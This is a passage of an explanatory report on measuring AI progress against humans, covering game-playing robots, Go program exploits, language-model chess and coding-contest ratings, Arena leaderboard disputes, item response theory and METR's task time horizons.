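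In April 2025 Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, played five "elite" players and two professionals from the Japanese league. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both against the professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won 7 of 13 individual games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals. By Elo's formula, Ace was about 30 points above the elite players and 310 below the professionals, though with so few games either figure could be wrong by more than 100 points.

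Ace then improved quickly. In December 2025 it played four new opponents, beating both elite players and one of the two professionals. It beat more professionals in March 2026. 72news.ru, citing New Scientist, reports that it has beaten players from the world's top 25. Ace has therefore reached the upper part of the human range, but it has not beaten the best player in the world. The first win over a professional came 42 years after the first table tennis robots.

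Some of Ace's advantages have little to do with what people mean by skill at table tennis. It reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an athlete, and Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it, said that its lack of visible reactions made it harder to play against. Humanoid robots also have to keep their balance, and they have achieved less. Twelve teams of humanoids played one another in Beijing in August 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*. Another humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in a demonstration rather than a match. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), the robots at the event had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table.

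Drones have been competitive with the best human pilots for longer. In a study published in 2023, the University of Zurich's drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi.

Machines may have passed through the human range most quickly in running on two legs. The fastest humanoid robot in the Beijing half-marathon of April 2025 took about 2 hours 40 minutes, slower than many amateurs. A year later the winning robot took 48 minutes, well under the human record. But a race against the clock needs no tactics, and motor vehicles outran humans long ago, so the robots' win is recent only because the event requires legs.

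### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

All of these dates, like Elo's formula, assume that players can be ranked from weakest to strongest. If A scores 70% against B and B scores 70% against C, the formula predicts that A will score 84% against C. But C may have a style that troubles A, and may score 70% against A instead. Skill is then non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each player scores 50% overall, so a joint fit gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even result in every pairing.

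The ratings then depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose a fourth player joins who plays exactly like C. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, B now scores 57% overall and A scores 43%, even though none of the original three has changed how they play. The fit puts B about 70 points above A, which predicts a 60% score for B against A, but B actually scores only 30%.

Two handicap results from 1997 imply very different strengths for HandTalk, then the leading Go program. Late that year, three trainee professionals each gave it 11 stones, and two of them lost, which makes HandTalk about 6 kyu on computer-go.info's scale. Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* reports that Janice Kim, a 1 dan professional, beat it the same year after giving it 25 stones, which makes it no better than about 19 kyu on the same scale.

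Familiarity with a program's weaknesses can make an even bigger difference. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had studied HandTalk over many games, beat it in 1998 after giving it a 20-stone handicap. According to computer-go.info, he played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament one. His win implies a strength of about 25 kyu, almost 20 stones below what the trainees' games suggested. If programs improved by one stone a year, the choice of opponent would make a difference of nearly two decades. The site's graph of progress leaves out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, so neither Kim's win nor Gailly's appears on it.

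Programs that used Monte Carlo search were harder to exploit because their play was partly random, so an opponent could not count on them to repeat a mistake. But even stronger programs can still be exploited. Since 2022, researchers have trained specialized opponents that beat top Go programs in most of their games but lose to ordinary amateurs, whom the top programs beat.

A rating measures a player's average strength, which is how well it does against typical opponents. It doesn't measure worst-case strength, which is how well the player does against the opponent best prepared to beat it. Top Go programs passed the best humans in average strength in about 2017, but their worst-case strength was still poor years later. Human players have weaknesses too, but a person who keeps losing to the same trick usually notices and adapts during the match. A program with a fixed network can't learn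 from its losses in this way.

Draughts is the clearest example of the opposite case. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, and they found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. A program using it has no exploitable weakness from that position, but it may win fewer games against weak players than a program that sets traps, and so have a lower rating. Bowling's poker program is similar, because no opponent can expect to win much from it in the long run.

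Grace's date for the Go crossing also depends on skill being transitive. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo beat the May version, which had beaten Ke Jie, but it doesn't strictly follow that the October version would have beaten Ke. The inference is probably safe here, because AlphaGo's lead was large and Ke had no chance to study the new version for weaknesses.

### Which games have crossing times

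A game's crossing time can be measured only after a machine has crossed the human range. A list compiled in 2026 of machines that entered the range after 1950 can't include a crossing longer than 76 years, even if many tasks will eventually take longer. Table tennis would not have been on such a list in 2020, and StarCraft is on it only because the top of its human range is defined as one strong professional. The average of completed crossings therefore understates how long machines take in general.

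Companies tend to put large teams on a game when they think it is within reach, and Brundage suggests that AlphaGo would not have been worth attempting ten years earlier. If other companies do the same, progress in many games will speed up near the top of the human range, partly because funding increased at that point.

Grace discusses this problem for algorithms in general and prefers contests that began before anyone knew how fast progress would be. For example, programs for Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem, improved by 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions. Surveys that chose their test problems afterwards found much faster progress. By this standard, the Ing challenges and the Swedish chess list are good evidence, since their organizers set them up long before machines reached the top. The image classification result is weaker evidence, because AI Impacts chose both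 human baselines after machines had passed them.

The sample is also biased in the other direction, toward slow crossings, because it leaves out tasks that machines mastered at once. Early electronic computers could already do arithmetic faster than any person, so machines passed through the human range in almost no time, but people don't list arithmetic beside chess and Go. They remember the games that were hard for machines, and those games have long records. Tasks that machines have yet to master are missing too, and there is no reason to expect the two omissions to cancel out.

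## Language models rated in games, contests and paired votes

Programmers built each machine described so far for a single task. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text and will attempt almost any task described in words. They also get Elo-style ratings, based on chess games, programming contests and votes by people who compare two models' answers. Only the programming contests have pitted models against the best humans.

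### Chess played through text

In LLM Chess, a test that the independent researcher Maxim Saplin started in 2024, a language model plays Black. On each turn it can view the board, get a list of legal moves or make a move. When Saplin first ran the test, no model won a game against an opponent that picked legal moves at random.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, kept the random opponent as a first hurdle, with 30 games for each model. Some of the models that cleared it then played Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength, which serves as the anchor. Its weakest level has a rating of about 250 on the Chess.com scale and each further level adds 125, so level 10 stands at 1375. With the opponents' ratings fixed, the model's rating is the value of R that satisfies

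Σ (Sᵢ − Eᵢ(R)) = 0

where Sᵢ is the result of game i and Eᵢ(R) is Elo's expected score against that opponent. In other words, R is the rating at which the model's expected points equal the points it actually scored. OpenAI's model o3, on a setting that limits how long it reasons, came out at 758, slightly above the average Chess.com player. That figure is only as good as Dragon's levels, which may not lose games in the way that people with the same ratings do.

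Kaggle, a data-science site, and Google DeepMind launched another test, Game Arena, in August 2025. According to Jacobs's *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*, the models got 60 minutes a move but no chess engine and no list of legal moves. They played one another, so the results alone determine only the differences between the models' ratings. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred games between every pair of models, though Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes the organizers as saying 40 or more. Chessdom also gives "estimated human" ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for xAI's Grok 4, but does not explain the conversion.

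o3 had two ratings in the same year, 928 points apart. The limit on its reasoning in LLM Chess accounts for some of the gap, and the difference between the two scales may account for more of it.

The format of the test also affects scores. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 73% against the random mover under the standard rules of LLM Chess. It scored 97% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves and the model only had to choose one. By Elo's formula, that is a gain of about 410 points from a change in format alone. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%. These figures are rough, with 30 games in each condition, but a person's chess would hardly change this much with the way the board was presented.

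### What an illegal move costs

Language models sometimes attempt illegal moves, and testers handle these in different ways. LLM Chess allows three attempts at a valid answer before the model loses the game. The ChessBenchLLM leaderboard allows one retry. In an early trial on Chess.com, dkb.blog's *ChatGPT's Chess Elo is 1400* had the model resign as soon as it suggested an illegal move.

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are illegal, independently of one another, and that it makes 40 moves in a game. If the first illegal answer loses the game, the model forfeits 55% of its games. If it gets one retry per move, it forfeits under 2%. A model that would otherwise score 75% scores 33% under the strict rule, a drop of about 310 Elo points. Retries help less than this in practice because real errors are not independent. A model that has lost track of the position will probably go wrong again.

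Kolasani and colleagues found that models not specially trained to reason step by step lost 72% of their chess games against an opponent that moved at random because they failed to give valid answers. Reasoning models lost 24% this way. Very few games ended with the model being checkmated. At this level, the rating therefore mostly measures whether a model can follow the rules and finish a game.

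### Chess ratings from one generation to the next

GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, already had a rating of 1402 after 19 games in dkb.blog's trial. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 1750 for a version of it. Set beside later results, these figures make progress look very odd:

| Test | Model | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| dkb.blog, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 1402 | Chess.com |
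| 2023 estimate | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 1750 | games against Stockfish |
| LLM Chess, 2025 | o3, low effort | 758 | Chess.com, through Dragon |
| Game Arena, August 2025 | o3 | 1686 | estimated human rating |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | the leaderboard's own |

The last row comes from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3 took different tests, so their ratings do not show that o3 was 1,000 points worse. In dkb.blog's trial, GPT-3.5 got the full list of moves so far, much like the game records in its training text, and only had to continue it. LLM Chess gives models no move history.

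The rate of improvement depends on which rows we compare. From the 2023 estimate to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best rating rose by 119 points, or about 45 a year. This is close to the long-run rate for chess engines, but it mixes different scales. Within LLM Chess, which uses one scale, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 48% against the random mover, and o3 on low effort, released the following April, scored 95%. That is a gain of over 500 rating points in five months, or more than 1,200 a year. However, it covers a single event, the arrival of models that reason before they answer, and partly reflects a rule that ends long games as draws.

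Saplin reports in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that by September 2025 GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 models led the chess rankings in February 2026, with a large gain over the Gemini 2.5 generation. These results are good enough to compare models with casual and club players, but not precise enough to estimate how fast the best models are improving.

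Specialist chess engines are far ahead of language models. Stockfish had passed 3700 on one rating list by August 2025, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. The difference comes from training and search, because networks of the same general type as language models can play well if they learn from chess games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports a rating of 2630 for a language model trained on chess.

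General models can also produce strong chess by adapting a program that plays it. In late 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude adapt Stockfish to a 200 MHz PC from 1995. With ten seconds a move, the adapted program played at about 3,100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software*. That is about 1,200 points above the highest rating in the table. A language model's chess rating therefore describes what it can do without tools. That allows a fair comparison with a person at a board, but it doesn't reflect how people use these models.

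### Estimating a contest rating after the fact

In programming contests, people and models both submit programs that must pass hidden tests. Codeforces, a website that holds regular timed contests, rates its members on a scale similar to Elo's. The rating gap between two contestants predicts how often one will finish above the other. Models have mostly not competed there openly, so developers estimate what the models' ratings would have been.

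*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI rates a model by simulating its entry in past contests. The method calculates the model's total score in each contest and the place that score would have earned, then finds the rating that makes those places most probable given the human contestants' ratings. When tested on people, the method recovered their known ratings. It placed o3 among the top 200 active members, though the best humans remained much stronger.

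*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) estimates a model's rating from the problems it solves or fails, not from its place in the contest. After each contest, Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty, the rating at which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving it. Each problem can then stand in for an opponent with that rating in Elo's formula. The estimate is the rating that best fits the model's successes and failures, pulled slightly towards a value assumed beforehand. Unlike OpenAI's method, this one can't credit a model for speed. On Codeforces a problem usually earns fewer points the later a contestant solves it, so a model that answers in minutes can finish above people who solved the same problems.

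The number of attempts matters even more. A model rated 200 points below a problem's difficulty has a 24% chance of solving it. If it gets three independent attempts and only the best one counts, the chance rises to 56%, as if the model were rated about 240 points higher. A model's attempts tend to fail in the same way, so the real gain is smaller, but it can still be large. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) tested a method that repeatedly writes, evaluates and refines solutions. The method raised a small model's score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems from 291 to 468 out of 600.

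A model's rating also depends on which problems are used. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gave that system a Codeforces rating of 3455 in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the company computed the figure itself, from one attempt at each of 222 problems that appeared between April and October 2025. Allowing only one attempt is strict, but the company left out problems with a difficulty of 1500 or less. By the rating formula, a player rated 3455 should fail such problems about once in 77,000 tries. Occasional careless mistakes on them would therefore lower a model's rating, and people in a real contest can't skip them without losing points.

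The problems were also up to ten months old, and solutions appear online soon after a contest. A developer can exclude the solutions from training, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did. For these reasons, 3455 and o3's place in the top 200 aren't directly comparable, and dividing the difference by a year would give a rate with little meaning.

### Live contests against people

Live contests remove the problem of old questions, and they have produced the clearest results:

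| Contest | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | behind only 5 of 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | all 12 problems, enough for first place |
| AtCoder heuristic finals 2025 | OpenAI | second |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | Sakana AI | first, ahead of 804 people |
| AtCoder finals, July 2026 | OpenAI | first in both divisions |
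| IOI 2026 | Nemotron system | 535.4 out of 600; best human 498.27 |

The IOI is for school students and the ICPC for university teams. AtCoder is a Japanese contest site. In its heuristic contests, entrants look for the best approximate solution to a problem too hard to solve exactly. The OpenAI results come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The last row comes from Ginsburg. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report a gold-medal result for Google in the same ICPC finals.

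OpenAI's two IOI results give a rough rate of improvement. By Elo's formula, a contestant who finishes ahead of 49% of the field is 7 points below a typical opponent, and one who finishes ahead of 98% is 676 points above. The gain is therefore about 680 points in one year. This is probably an underestimate because the field includes both strong and weak contestants, although one contest a year is a small sample.

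A single win is weaker evidence of skill than a rating. Sakana's agent beat 804 people in a contest in December 2025, but CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that its virtual rating would have placed it 66th among AtCoder's active members. In earlier contests it had finished between 8th and 53rd.

The 2026 finals are harder to explain as luck. In the algorithm division, where exact solutions count, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and two of the problems were not solved by any of the 12 finalists. The system also won the heuristic division, although the organizers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's model a year earlier, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's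 heuristic score.

AI systems that competed under the same rules as humans did not have the same resources. At IOI 2026 the Nemotron system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, but a computer can generate many candidate solutions at once within those limits. OpenAI's system in Tokyo also used extra computing power during the contest. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that Sakana's win cost about $1,300 in fees for other companies' models. That is expensive for a four-hour contest, but much less than it would cost to assemble a comparable group of human experts.

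Of the ratings here, contest results allow the most direct comparison with people. In programming under contest conditions, machines went from the middle of the IOI field to above its best contestant in two years. Those two years cover only part of the crossing time, because anyone who qualifies for the IOI is already far above a beginner. Human contests may stop being useful for measuring machines, because a perfect score sets no upper limit on a system's estimated rating.

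### Contestants who use AI themselves

The scale set by human contestants may also have shifted. CNews notes that contestants in AtCoder's heuristic contests often use generative AI, within limits. Some contestants in unsupervised online contests may also use it where the rules forbid it.

If some contestants are using AI, ratings in the pool should deflate, because aided contestants would take points from unaided ones, as underrated juniors do in chess. The difficulty ratings of problems would also fall, because contestants at every rating would solve more of them. A model solving the same kind of problem would then get a lower rating than it would have two years earlier, and its progress relative to unaided people would look slower than it was. Contestants might also have learned from AI and become better without it, which would make the correction needed smaller.

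There is little direct evidence of how large either effect is. Supervised finals are a safer comparison for now, because the organizers can control what help people get. But they cover few contestants and problems, so they are much more useful for determining who won than for measuring the rate of improvement.

### Ratings from paired votes

Arena, first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has rated language models since 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site treats each vote as a game and fits all the ratings together with the Bradley–Terry model. By August 2026 its main text list was based on more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

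LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the rating of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 so that lists from different dates can be compared. This keeps the overall level of ratings steady when new models enter, but ratings can still shift if the voters or their questions change. If visitors start asking harder programming questions, and Mixtral is especially bad at those, every model that handles them better gains points relative to Mixtral without having changed.

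Voters also respond to presentation. When Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. This warning is fair for short chats but less convincing where voters can try out a working web page, as on Arena's front-end list.

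### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena's ratings and concerns which models enter and how often they play. It covers 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions were equally good, the highest of several noisy scores would tend to be too high. The best of 50 is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. Arena's published margins imply a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the bias with 50 versions would be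 around 14 points.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena, similarly puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in after release. LMArena rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues that showed gains of over 100 points, because its result depends on an arbitrary spread between versions. For the best of ten versions to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points.

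The operators are right that luck alone causes only a small bias. But versions can really differ, and a company that tests 27 of them can pick the one that voters like best. The operators see this as an improvement that a good benchmark should reward, while Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting to Arena. Llama 4 is a good example of their concern. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its entry was a version customized for human preference. Arena also added the released version separately.

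The second complaint is about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points. Arena's operators object that this test has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. That is a sound reason to doubt that the gain on Arena would be the same size, but it doesn't show that such training has no effect there.

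One of the disputes is mostly about definitions. The operators say Singh and colleagues put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true share is 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from models whose developers release only the trained weights, with 29.7%, for a combined 38.6%.

The third problem affects measurements of progress most. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in votes, while the official list of retired models had 47. A retired model keeps a rating based on the prompts and opponents it had before it was retired. It can be compared with newer models only through chains of other models, and if the prompts changed along the way, the comparisons in the chain do not measure the same skill. Kominek's self-play experiment with chess engines went wrong because of a similar lack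 of direct games.

LMArena changed some of its rules in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025). It now publishes a list of retired models and marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It still lets companies test several versions and withdraw them, though Singh and colleagues had asked it to limit companies to about three versions and publish every score.

### How fast Arena scores rise

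Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the main text list at the end of November 2026 with a rating of 1527 ± 10, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available in February, was rated 1503 ± 3. Both ratings come from the same fit, so drift between editions doesn't affect the difference. A gain of 24 points in about nine months is 32 points a year, though the published margins make anything from 18 to 46 plausible. With a 24-point gap, voters would prefer the newer model only about 53% of the time.

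Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1502, no better than Opus 4.6. The company may still have made progress in those months. On many everyday prompts, both answers are probably good enough that voters choose between them on style. This would limit rating gaps on the list, much as frequent draws do among top chess engines.

The top score rose much faster on Arena's front-end list, where voters compare web pages built by models. It went from 1691 on 21 August to 1822 at the end of November, a rate of about 480 points a year. Over the same period, Qwen 3.8 Max went from 1669 to 1671 and Kimi K3 Max fell from 1674 to 1658, so drift in the scale explains little of the rise. A model at the new top score would win 68% of votes against one at the old top score.

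New scores can shift as more votes come in. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Argon 1525 points after 4,892 votes in October. By late November it had 1520 points after 28,856 votes. The five-point drop is within the margin of error, but it equals about two months of progress on the text list.

Neither rate measures how models compare with people. People vote on Arena, but only on models' answers, so the pool has no human rating. Getting one would require experts to answer the same prompts anonymously, within a time limit.

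## Measuring progress on tests that have no opponent

Most tests of language models are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called benchmarks, with no opponents or voters. A model's score is the percentage it gets right. Like an old version of a chess engine, a benchmark doesn't change, so every new model faces the same standard. However, percentages are a poor unit for measuring how fast models improve.

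### Why percentages make poor rates

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, they reported that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, a gain of 66 percentage points in about 22 months, or 36 a year. At that pace a model would answer every question correctly within nine months. The measured rate would then drop to zero, even if models kept improving as fast as before.

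Scores also flatten before they reach 0% or 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that errors in some benchmarks keep even a perfect model below 100%, and that random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options.

Elo's formula can be used to estimate how much percentages distort progress. If we treat the benchmark as an opponent, as with Codeforces problems, a rise from 50% to 55% is worth 35 rating points, while a rise from 94% to 99% is worth 320. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes to about 610 points, or 330 a year. This estimate is probably too low, because it treats all the questions as equally hard. When some are easy and others nearly impossible, a given gain in ability changes fewer answers.

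Percentages can also mislead when we compare benchmarks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that in less than a year the best scores rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The first gain is twice the second in percentage points, but about three times the second by Elo's formula (320 points against 110).

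### One scale for many benchmarks

Designers of school exams have long had the same problem, and their solution is item response theory. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, and b is the difficulty of the question on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above a question answers it correctly 73% of the time, and a model two units above it does so 88% of the time. If a is 2, those chances rise to 88% and 98%.

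Elo's formula has the same shape, with the same discrimination for every pairing. When the discrimination, a, is 1, one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

The formula can link models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. All the questions have a = 1.

- The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we can set at 0.
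- The third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. Its ability is therefore 2, and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 4.
- The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 4. It should score 98% on the easy one.

But if the hard benchmark's discrimination were only 0.5, the third model's score of 12% would put it 4 units below the benchmark instead of 2, and the new model's ability would come out at 6. With only one linking model, we can't tell which answer is right, so the method needs many models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

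Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the research organization Epoch AI, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. As with Elo ratings, the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

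On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A gain of 0.55 units would equal 96 Elo points on WinoGrande but 191 on a benchmark with twice the discrimination, so it makes little sense to compare this rate with chess engines' 40 points a year.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of skill. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks slightly, because few models have scored well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

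Epoch AI regularly updates a version on a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores about 150.

### Tasks measured in human time

An index value of 150 says little about what a model can do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, expresses ability as human working time instead. It has people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. Each model then attempts each task about six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve that it fits to the results, which we can write as

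ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 128 minutes and β is 0.6, the model has a 65% chance of success on a task half that long and a 35% chance on one twice that long. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 26 minutes.

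*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that the time-horizon method applies item response theory, using the logarithm of human time as a proxy for difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon counts as one unit of ability.

The horizon measures difficulty, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

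The two scales largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts METR's horizons fairly well through the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. The last column below comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
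| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Some of this agreement is built in, because Ho and colleagues chose the formula's two constants to fit METR's earlier estimates.

METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. For models released since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days with the old tasks (4.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days with the new ones (6.9-fold). The choice of tasks therefore has a large effect on the measured rate.

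By early 2026 the tasks were too short for the best models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Mythos's score on a capability index to estimate its horizon at about 40 hours, which is longer than the 30 hours people took on the longest task.

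In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. The models designed no new tests of AI that METR's staff considered useful when asked to do so, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

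### The people behind the human times

A time horizon is only as reliable as its human baseline. METR's testers are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to a review of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid testers extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours.

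About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 2 and 8 hours and two give up, the task counts as 4 hours. The people who gave up would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. But METR thinks its times are too long overall, because its testers are new to each project and someone who already knew it would be faster. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

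Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the sample of people is far too small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. The sampling problem matters more for the level of the horizons than for their growth. If every listed time were twice the true time, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling every four months. If the 16-hour tasks really take people 8 hours, the true doubling time is 5.3 months. Long tasks also lack measured times most often.

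OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is relevant to the complaint about realism because it estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks inside the company. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. These horizons are far shorter than METR's estimates, but they double every five months, which is close to METR's rate.

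On the same curves, the horizon at 80% success rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. That extrapolates a long way from two groups of tasks, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. Naam puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 to 41 times those seen inside OpenAI and Google. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The disagreement is therefore mainly about reliability on messy work, for which OpenAI only estimates how long humans take.

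A human baseline also goes out of date. If programmers with AI help now need half the listed time for a task, a model with an eight-hour horizon matches four hours of their work.

This problem is harder in tests of forecasting. People and models give probabilities for future events, and testers often score them by the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Newer models can't be fairly tested on the old questions because their training data may contain the answers, so testers have to write new ones. If testers keep using the old human score, they are comparing people and models on different questions.

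The difficulty of the questions can change forecasting scores a lot. A forecaster who knows only that half of the events happen, and always answers 50%, gets an error of 0.25. If 5% of the events happen, a forecaster who always answers 5% gets an error of about 0.05 with no more insight. A new model could therefore beat an old human baseline because its questions were easier. Old models are also poor baselines, because their knowledge of the news becomes more out of date every month. The surest remedy is to have people answer each new set of questions alongside the models, which is expensive.

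### Whether progress has sped up

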